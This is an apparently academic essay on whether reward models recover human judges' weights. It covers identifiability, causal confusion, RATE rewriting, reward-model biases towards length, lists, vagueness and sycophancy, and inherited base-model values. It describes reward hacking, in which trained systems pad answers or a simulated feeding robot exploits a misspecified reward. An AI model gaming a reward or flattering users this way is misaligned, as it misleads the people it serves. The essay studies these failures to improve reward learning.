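Suppose that two scorers rate responses on accuracy and length, and that both cues are standardised and normally distributed. The accuracy scorer gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and length a weight of 0.3. The length scorer does the reverse. If the correlation between the two cues is ρ, the correlation between the two scores is

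r = (0.42 + 0.58ρ) / (0.58 + 0.42ρ)

where 0.58 is 0.7² + 0.3² and 0.42 is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3. The scorers put a random pair of responses in the same order with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between accuracy and length | Correlation between the scores | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 76% |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 61% |

If longer answers usually contained more correct detail, accuracy and length might have a correlation of 0.8. A reward model with the two weights swapped would then still pick the same answer as one with the right weights on 92% of pairs. Its measured accuracy would fall by less than 8 percentage points, because the pairs on which the two models differ tend to be close ones, where a real judge's choice is hard to predict anyway.

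More data help, but slowly. The scorers disagree only about responses whose accuracy and length differ. When the two cues have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of that difference is a fifth of what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a regression would need roughly five times as many pairs to estimate the gap between the two weights equally well. At a correlation of 0.98 it would need about 50 times as many, and at a correlation of 1 no amount of data would be enough.

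### Why equal weights do so well

This problem arises because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate highly, a finding that pleasantly surprised psychologists. Dawes traces it to a 1938 paper by Wilks. Even when two cues X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

In one study that Dawes describes, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts about them. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades. Regression models of the students' predictions reached 0.50, but models with random weights of the right sign reached 0.51 and equal weights reached 0.60. The best possible weights would have reached 0.69. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because moving the weights away from the best ones hardly changes the predictions.

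A flat maximum is good for anyone who only wants predictions, but it also means that good predictions are weak evidence for any particular set of weights. For the maximum to be flat, the weights need the right signs and the cues also shouldn't be negatively correlated. When a user is mistaken, for instance, accurate answers will tend to be less agreeable, so we could learn much more about the weights from a judge's choices.

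### How training exposes the difference

Using the wrong scorer to pick the best of many existing responses would do little harm. If scores are normally distributed, the wrong scorer achieves a fraction r of the right scorer's improvement, where r is the correlation between their scores. This fraction is about 97% when the cues have a correlation of 0.8.

Training an AI system against the score is riskier because the system can produce responses unlike those in the data. In the original data, responses that are two standard deviations longer than average are also, on average, 1.6 standard deviations more accurate. A system in training may learn to pad its answers, which adds length without accuracy. Suppose it makes its answers two standard deviations longer and, by adding careless claims, one standard deviation less accurate. The accuracy scorer's score changes by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1,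 and the length scorer's by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = +1.1. Training against the accuracy scorer would therefore mildly discourage the padding, while training against the length scorer would strongly reward it, even though the two scorers agreed on 92% of the original pairs.

### Predicting a judge without describing the judge's thinking

So far both scorers have used weighted sums, but a judge might not add anything up. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that even perfect prediction would not show how a judge thinks. He gave two formulas for combining cues X and Y:

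X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The second calculation squares, multiplies and takes a root, but it gives the same answer as the first whenever X + Y isn't negative. No set of judgments could show which one the judge had used.

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. The formula is correct and useful for many purposes, but it leaves out the structure. Hoffman thought a regression describes a judge in the same way.

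One of Hoffman's examples was a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. The psychologist claimed to look for patterns, such as two scales that counted only if both were quite high or both quite low. Hoffman built a model with these combinations and with extra emphasis on extreme scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while an ordinary weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

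A weighted sum can imitate a complex rule. In a 1961 experiment that Dawes recounts, researchers assigned values to ellipses by multiplying their size, eccentricity and greyness two at a time and adding the three products. An equally weighted sum of the three cues still correlated 0.97 with those values. Hoffman's complex model was also only one way to turn the psychologist's description into a formula, and a better formula might have outperformed the weighted sum.

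Something like this happened with Meehl's data on psychotic and neurotic patients, which Goldberg used to show that models could beat clinicians. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses the clinicians' ratings with models that account for how widely each patient's scores vary. These models fit better than the weighted sum. According to the paper, earlier searches for nonlinear judgment had failed because nobody had good nonlinear models to test.

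Cues that the researcher leaves out also make the weights harder to recover. In the lens model equation, C is higher when judges know something useful that the weighted sums miss. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the values of the cues and 0.13 when people had to work them out for themselves, as judges of AI responses do.

### Rules that take one cue at a time

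Some judges may use a sequential rule, which checks cues in order and stops at the first one that settles the matter. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested such a rule on bail decisions in two courts. The simple rule was based on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous court, and it predicted the outcomes better than a more complex model that reflected the principles of due process. Dhami described the courts as "passing the buck". The earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases.

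A judge of AI responses could follow a similar rule, choosing the response without a serious error, then the clear one if they tie on errors, and then the long one if they also tie on clarity. If each cue is either present or absent, a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 always gives the same choice. Each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so clarity and length together can never make up for a serious error. Karelaia and Hogarth call such weights non-compensatory.

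Weights of 90, 9 and 1 would also produce the same choices. Accuracy gets 57% of the total weight in the first set and 90% in the second. A researcher can't tell from a consistent judge's choices which set is correct, and there is no reason to think either is, because the judge doesn't weigh anything. Such a judge might still divide 100 points among the cues if asked, but comparing those points with regression weights would be a poor test of self-insight.

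It is unclear how common sequential rules are. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared Dhami's rule with weighting models on 639 files from traffic courts. They let each model choose its own number of cues and tested it on cases not used to fit it. They did not reproduce Dhami's result, but the simple rule fitted nearly as well as weighting with only a fraction of the cues. Most people in Morris and colleagues' study of homes and films also took some shortcut.

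Interviews suggest that people use a mixture of methods. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans explained how they would decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or treated a cue nonlinearly in some other way. Someone with a threshold might, for example, ignore age unless a patient was over 70. Some narrowed the decision to a few cues, and some gave each patient points for favourable attributes, which is close to equal weighting. Four changed opinions they had expressed earlier in the interview. These are people's own accounts, which may be tidier than their actual decisions. Still, a weighted sum could predict many of their choices without matching the methods they described. Its predictions would be wrong mainly in unusual cases, such as when one patient is just past a person's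 threshold.

### What unlimited data could establish

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a learner could discover from infinitely many comparisons. "Partial identifiability" means that the data narrow down the true reward but leave several candidates that fit equally well. In the paper's setting, an agent in a finite world earns some reward at each step, and a judge compares stretches of the agent's behaviour.

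If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, comparisons of every possible stretch of a run determine the reward for every step that can occur. If the judge compares only complete runs from the beginning, some ambiguity remains because, for example, moving reward from a late step to an early one can leave the comparisons unchanged.

The judge's mistakes help because, under the formula, how often a judge picks the weaker option reveals how far the stronger one leads. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal the order of the options but might not reveal the distances between them. Those distances matter when the results of an action are uncertain. For example, a developer choosing between a chatbot that always gives decent answers and one that gives excellent answers half the time and poor ones the other half needs to know how much better an excellent answer is than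 a decent one.

The conditions are demanding because the learner must know exactly how often the judge would choose each option in every pair, and the judge's mistakes must follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are finite and that people are unlikely to fit the formula perfectly. Most preference datasets fall far short of these conditions because they usually contain only one judgment of each pair.

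Moreover, the theorem recovers scores rather than weights. If accuracy and length always rose together, a learner could know the exact score of every response without knowing how much each cue contributed. The theorem also places no limits on the reward for impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues warn that if the reward is later used in very different situations, it will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. A similar problem arises when training pushes a chatbot into a new style of writing.

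### Telling mistakes from values

Even perfect data on people's behaviour would not be enough by itself to reveal what they want, because behaviour also depends on how they turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process a planner, which includes all of a person's biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable planner.

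Perhaps the invented judge values accuracy, clarity and length in the revealed proportions of 30, 20 and 50. Or perhaps the judge values them at 60, 30 and 10, as stated, but long answers are distracting, which adds 40 points to length and takes 30 from accuracy and 10 from clarity. Both accounts predict the same choice in every pair, so collecting more pairs can't show which is right. A third account fits just as well, in which the judge wants short, confusing and inaccurate answers but always chooses the answer they want less.

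Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. By that measure, "the judge wants nothing and behaves like this" and "the judge wants to do whatever the judge does" are both at least as simple as any sensible explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first because it assumes a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

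A regression can still estimate that length has a weight of 50 in the judge's choices, but this doesn't show that the judge values length that much. Developers who treat Bradley-Terry scores as a measure of what people want draw that conclusion by assuming that mistakes are random, so that any consistent influence counts as a value. People who prefer the stated weights assume that judges are right about which influences are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that they can't be derived from observation alone.

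This problem is less hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. Most people would call it a mistake for a judge who wants a right answer to choose a wrong one because of its length. They might agree less if the judge chose it for its pleasant tone.

### Learning the wrong cause

A reward model can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes and the data are plentiful. One cause is causal confusion, in which the model learns to rely on a feature that merely accompanies what caused the preferences. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in reward learning.

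The researchers used three simulated robots, each with a known true reward. A program compared pairs of movements according to that reward, so the labels contained no human error. They trained a small neural network on 52,326 pairs, used it to train a robot, and compared the result with a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
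|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Nearly all the movements in the feeding robot's data approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a falling value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. In front of the face, this works as well as rewarding closeness. But the value keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got its highest scores by moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good behaviour, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the robots' training.

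Removing irrelevant features from the network's input helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose main problem involved a relevant feature. When the network could not observe the food, which was relevant to the task, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it.

Tien and colleagues also added random mistakes that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which should help, according to Skalse and colleagues. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the robots' performance collapsed. The two results don't conflict, because Skalse and colleagues assume infinite data, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed number of pairs. The result from Tien and colleagues is more relevant to developers.

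These were small networks trained from scratch on simulated robots, but most of today's reward models start from language models pretrained on a lot of text. That pretraining might prevent some confusions and introduce others. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion" and relates it to a well-known case in a video game. The coin was always on the right during training, so the agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

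### Better data and better models of choice

The most direct remedy is to separate the cues. A developer can add pairs in which the longer response is less accurate, or pair two versions of one answer that differ only in padding. In the two-scorer example, only 8% of pairs distinguish the scorers when the correlation between the cues is 0.8, compared with 39% when it is −0.5. The developer can also choose new pairs during training, favoring those on which plausible reward models disagree. Tien and colleagues consider this approach promising but explored it only briefly.

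This remedy works only for the cues a developer thinks of. Some cues are also hard to separate, since an answer with one more useful fact is nearly always longer. Artificial pairs also may not measure the weights a judge normally uses. A judge who usually treats length as a sign of thoroughness might stop doing so after seeing a few dozen padded answers. That would probably improve the judging, but the data would no longer describe the policy the developer set out to measure.

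Richer feedback can fill other gaps. If judges say how much better one response is, they show the size of the difference, which a consistent judge's choices alone may not. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar things open when they come from the same environment, so collecting judgments in more varied situations may help more than asking different kinds of questions. Judges' reasons and stated weights can also indicate which influences they regard as mistakes, but this helps only if the developer trusts judges to understand their own judgments, which is another assumption about human error.

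The third remedy is a better model of choice, such as one that allows for thresholds, sequential rules or a known bias. If researchers had independent evidence that hurry makes people favour long answers, they could include that effect in the model and correct for it. But a more flexible model can fit the same choices in more ways. If it allows for every possible bias, choices alone can't determine the weights, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

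### Training people to fit the model

Developers could train people to choose as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

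A person can sensibly compare two paths in at least two ways. One is to add up the points earned within each path, which is what most reward learning methods assume people do. The other is to measure how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. A path that detours to collect coins can earn more points than another path and still have higher regret.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards each standard. Showing participants the relevant figure for each path worked for both standards. Teaching people to calculate it, with ten participants in each group, also worked for both. But when people learned a standard in one game and then judged paths in another, only those trained to add up points moved significantly towards their target. Regret is harder to calculate, and the untrained group was already fairly close to it. The third method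 was to change the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead had a small but significant effect, but asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect.

In most cases the rewards learned from these choices also produced better driving. The clearest exception was the group trained to add up points and tested in the same game. Their choices fitted the model much better than the untrained group's, but the learned rewards performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the kind of ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues study, where people's choices can match a model's assumptions exactly and still fit more than one reward.

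Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that such training changes only how people express a reward, not the reward itself. That is believable in their experiment, because the points came from the rules of the game and every group learned the same ones. But judges of AI responses bring their own criteria, and nobody has a list of the correct points to check whether training changed those criteria. The two standards also differ only for sequences of decisions, so the method has no direct use for comparisons of single responses, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to be useful for longer tasks.

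Some training would be fairly harmless. Teaching judges to read both answers to the end, or to answer the same question every time, makes their choices more consistent without telling them what to value. Teaching them to ignore length does tell them what to value. If it works, the reward model will recover the developer's instructions rather than the judges' own weights, though that may be a good aim. Even teaching judges to weigh everything up, as a weighted sum requires, can alter their criteria. A judge who would reject any medical answer with a dangerous error, however clear the answer was, would have to learn to accept one if the rest of it was good enough.

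## Whether reward models add weights of their own

When several sets of weights fit judges' choices about equally well, something other than the choices must determine which set a reward model learns. It could be the base model, which already assigns some responses higher probability than others before training on any preference pairs. It could also be the training, which can turn a slight tendency in the labels into a strong one in the reward model. If either has much influence, a reward model could learn weights that its judges neither stated nor revealed through their choices.

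To find out whether a reward model adds weights of its own, researchers have to compare how much a cue affects the model's score with how much it affects people's choices. Even measuring the effect on the score is harder than it looks.

### Changing one cue at a time

To measure how a cue affects a reward model's score, it is better to change only that cue in a response and see how far the score moves than to compare the average scores of responses with and without it. Comparing averages mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of whatever accompanies it, such as typos that happen to be more common in negative film reviews. Language models can easily rewrite thousands of responses, but they rarely change only one thing.

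Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with a cue that should not affect a reward model's scores, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one so that it no longer did. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points, even though the rewrite also removed the typos.

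Their solution is to rewrite the response twice. GPT-4o turned the second version back into one that began with "It", now without typos, and this third version also scored −5.6. RATE leaves out the original and compares the two rewrites:

effect of cue = average of (score of the rewrite with the cue − score of the rewrite without it)

The difference here is correctly zero. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so its tendency to fix typos affects both and cancels out. When the researchers put typos in a larger share of the words, the simpler methods' estimates of the effect became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

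The proof that RATE works assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the change, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the cue is present. The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for other side effects. If GPT-4o adds headings whenever it makes a response longer and removes them whenever it makes one shorter, the second rewrite will not cancel the effect of the headings. The result also depends on the instruction, because "make this longer" could produce either padding or useful detail.

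For real reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of using simple averages. In most data, longer responses also differ in other ways that raise their scores.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting to compare reward models with people on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue they made 100 pairs, in which one version of a response had more of the cue than the other. The prompts for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers gave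 the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between having more of a cue and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. The reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of pairs.

This average covers large differences between cues. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. So the reward models were close to indifferent about both cues, and most of the gap comes from people's dislike of padding and technical language. The models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs.

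Two of the cues are better news for the view that reward models learn what people reward. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who each picked lists 89.5% of the time, but on unrelated pairs, would disagree on only about 19%. It shows that the models and the people share a strong liking for lists, but not that they make the same exceptions. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. The two still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, when unrelated choices would produce about 50%. (Three model judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, so the reward models were much closer to people.)

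#### How reliable were the judges?

Some of the disagreement must come from the human judges. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, leaving aside ties and fully split votes. Three judges voting by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time, though the option to vote for a tie may explain some of the shortfall. No reward model could match such votes pair by pair. The difference in overall rates is better evidence, because random votes would pull the judges' rate towards 50%, not down to 33.7%.

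The judges agreed with one another much more about vagueness, but they were the researchers themselves. The prompts were questions about research on language processing, which most people recruited online could not have judged. The researchers had designed the vague versions and regarded a preference for them as a flaw, so their votes may not represent those of other experts.

The vague versions may also have differed from the specific ones in format. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague response is a list of eight labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. If many pairs were like this, the models' bias toward lists could explain part of their apparent bias toward vagueness. RATE would not correct for this, because the formatting changes with the direction of the rewrite.

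### Who labelled the training data?

A reward model is supposed to copy the people who labelled its training data, but different people judged the test pairs. Prolific, an online recruitment service, supplied the test judges for every cue except vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but they don't say who labelled each of the existing datasets that Skywork combines, such as HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. Some of those labels may not have come from people. Model judges supply many of the labels in this field, including all 270,000 in another common training set, the Tulu mixture, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues report in *RewardBench 2* (2025).

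The 39.4% therefore has two possible explanations. The reward models may have distorted their labellers' preferences, or they may have accurately learned the preferences of labellers who differed from the test judges. A sample of 2,500 training pairs gives some idea of which explanation fits each cue.

On jargon, the reward models seem to have learned roughly the preference in their training labels. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, the labels favoured that response 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured the response with jargon 47.5% of the time, much closer to the labels' rate than to the test judges' 20.9%.

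For lists, the training labels favoured the formatted response 65.5% of the time, and the reward models favoured it 89.5% of the time. The models may have exaggerated the labellers' preference, but they could also have learned it accurately and applied it more consistently. The responses in the test pairs also differed in little besides the list, so even a moderate weight on lists would usually decide the choice. The test judges, who saw the same pairs, also chose lists far more often than the training labellers did.

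The reward models' preference for length and vagueness is harder to explain as copying from the labels. Each feature had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the test judges' choices, yet the reward models favoured both. This is the best evidence in the study that reward models acquire weights that are not in their labels. But a simple correlation across ordinary pairs is a poor measure of the weight labellers gave a feature. If longer responses in the training data also tended to contain more mistakes, labellers could have liked length for its own sake without choosing long responses more often.

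### Identical data and different base models

Researchers can also look for added weights without knowing what the labellers wanted, by comparing reward models trained on the same choices. If two such models weight a cue differently, at least one must have got its weight from something other than those choices.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, first tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. The researchers then used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while "communion" words, such as "love" and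 "friends", concern relationships.

Across 27 such questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 other questions that asked about the worst thing instead, as it should if the models were responding to the meaning of the words. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so both groups favoured communion, but the Gemma models did so more strongly.

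The base models showed the same difference before any reward training. Llama found agency words more probable as answers than Gemma did, and Gemma found communion words more probable. Christian and colleagues also expressed this as a reward. In theory, training a language model against a reward r multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where β sets the strength of the training. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. To stop very rare words from dominating, they weighted it by the average probability:

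score(word) = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a piece of formatting. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

#### Training on the same pairs

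Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and training settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed early on but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, without closing.

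They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and after 100,000 pairs they still differed from both. The gap was also striking in a pair of "generalizable reward models", or GRMs, which other researchers had trained on about 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork. GRM training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings. Two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested are GRMs, so this may have affected their weights too.

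The controlled training is strong evidence that the base model can influence a reward model's weights. It doesn't show which of the two models differed more from its labellers, because nobody asked the labellers about freedom and love. Christian and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, and updating the whole model might have erased more of the difference.

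The main limitation is that the answers were only one word long. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of two or nine word fragments, but a typical chatbot response has hundreds of words and many other cues. Preference data also rarely include questions about the greatest thing ever, so the labels provided little guidance on them and the base model could have a large influence on the result. A leaning towards communion would presumably matter much less when one response contains a bug and the other doesn't.

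### A leaning towards the base model's own writing

Malik and colleagues collected full-length responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models built on different base models score them all. Because scores from different reward models can't be compared directly, they converted the scores for each prompt into ranks. The eight responses didn't need to be equally good, since the researchers were comparing how different reward models ranked the same response.

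Reward models ranked the outputs of their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it held whether the reward models were trained on Tulu or Skywork data. The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu data, which came partly from Tulu models, ranked Tulu outputs higher.

This extends the finding about base models from single words to ordinary responses, though it doesn't identify the cues involved. The base model could pass on a preference for its own phrasing, typical length or way of organising an answer. It could also pass on its abilities, which matter because a reward model that can't tell whether a proof is valid can hardly give validity much weight. Reward models built on Qwen, which is itself strong at mathematics, did particularly well at recognising correct mathematics.

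The choice of base model also affected training in ways that benchmark accuracy did not reveal. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu system that initially averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. A reward model built on Llama scored 72.9% on their benchmark, but training with it raised the system's average only to 54.5. One built on Tulu scored 49.8% and raised the average to 60.2. They attribute the difference to the mismatch between the Llama base model and the Tulu system, but they don't show that a preference for familiar text caused it.

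### Representing a cue and using it

A base model could influence a reward model's weights by failing to represent a cue, or it could represent the cue well and the reward model could still give it little weight. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates these possibilities by adding a second lens to Brunswik's lens model. The first lens describes how a language model turns the cues in a text into an internal representation, and the second describes how it turns that representation into an answer.

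Researchers can inspect the first lens directly in a language model, which they can't do in a doctor. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact about the text from the model's internal state. If the probe succeeds where the model's own answer fails, the information was present in that state, but the answer didn't use it properly.

Laubrock scored both the probes and the models' answers with d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when the wrong item is picked more often than the right one. A d′ of 1 means picking the right item from a pair about 76% of the time. One test used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes identified every true statement. The answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, which tended to rate the false statements as more likely to be true. After training on example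 conversations, these scores rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54, the maximum, for Apertus, while the probes remained perfect.

In another test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again did well, but the models' own answers were often worse than guessing. In a set of chat messages, for example, Gemma 3 12B treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing when they were not. A lens-model analysis gave a G of −0.58, meaning that Gemma's weights were mostly the opposite of those that would have worked.

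Laubrock then tested how easily training could redirect the answers. He trained every version of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations, and some versions also on 1,994 news articles labelled as human or AI writing.

| Texts judged | No authorship labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
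| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Two thousand correct labels were enough to make the model's answers accurate on news and fairly accurate on textbook summaries. They made its answers on chat messages worse than guessing, although a probe could still distinguish AI-written messages from human-written ones (d′ = 1.32). The features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats, and the model applied what it had learned about news to both.

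These language models gave answers rather than scores, but a reward model has the same two parts. By analogy, it could represent a factual error and hardly penalise it, or learn a sensible weight from one kind of prompt and misapply it to another. Finding a cue inside a reward model with a probe would not show that the score depends on it. To show that, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the score changes, as RATE does. The division between the lenses is not perfectly clean, because training in OLMo 2 also changed how the model represented the negated statements themselves.

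### Can better data remove the added weights?

Defenders of faithful learning can accept most of this and still argue that the added weights come from too little data, or the wrong data. Some results support this. About 100,000 pairs did much to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. Far fewer can be enough when they target a particular cue, as Laubrock's 2,000 labels suggest and as Movva and colleagues found when they reversed 1,000 votes about refusals.

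Bharadwaj and colleagues tried training reward models not to favor their five cues. For each cue, they found training pairs in which neither response showed it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models further on only 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

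| Cue | Change in how often models chose more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear drop in disagreement, but with 100 pairs per cue, the study could easily have missed smaller changes in the others. The pattern is still plausible, because the new pairs always put the cue in the losing response, which trains a reward model to score the cue lower regardless of what people prefer. This helped where the model favored the cue more than people did. For lists, the model's rate of favoring the cue already matched people's, and for sycophancy it was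 already lower, so the training pushed it too low.

Counterfactual training of this kind is therefore a good way to correct a reward model's weights, but it doesn't recover the judges' weights, because the model learns the developer's decision that jargon is bad. To recover the judges' weights, the developer would have to show judges the rewritten pairs and train on their choices, including the cases where they preferred the list.

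The reply about data quantity is stronger, though the evidence covers only one contrast between two groups of words. The GRMs are a weak counterexample because their training was unusual. The Qwen models are a more serious one, because they had ordinary training and about as many pairs as had been enough for Llama and Gemma. More data should help most with cues that often differ between the responses judges compare. When a cue rarely differs, another 100,000 pairs of the same kind would add little information about it, and the reward model could keep the base model's preference.

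Developers could fill such gaps with targeted data, but few would have thought to check whether their reward model preferred freedom to love. Christian and colleagues found this preference by scoring entire vocabularies, which was possible only because the answers were so short.

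## Experiments that could decide between the answers

A direct test would compare the weight a reward model gives each criterion with the weight given by the people who labelled its training data, but each study so far has lacked part of this comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models against people who had not labelled the training data. Christian and colleagues compared reward models with one another. Chen and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with their ratings but trained no reward model.

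This proposed study would measure stated, revealed and learned weights for the same judges on the same pairs of responses.

### Collecting the judgments

Forty judges would each compare 800 pairs of short chatbot responses, 400 for training reward models and 400 for testing them. The judges would all see the same test pairs, each with their own training pairs. The responses would vary on five cues: accuracy, clarity, length, list formatting and agreement with the user's opinion. More cues would be more realistic, but judges tend to become less consistent as the number of cues rises, according to earlier research cited in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025).

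A language model would write the responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a useful method for changing one attribute of a response at a time. A language model picks out the words that bear on the attribute, then rewrites the response around those words, which keeps the rest of the text similar. The paper's 15 attributes include helpfulness, informativeness and verbosity, which overlap too much for this study, since a writer can hardly make an answer more informative without making it more helpful. The five cues above are easier to separate, since an answer can contain an error with or without padding.

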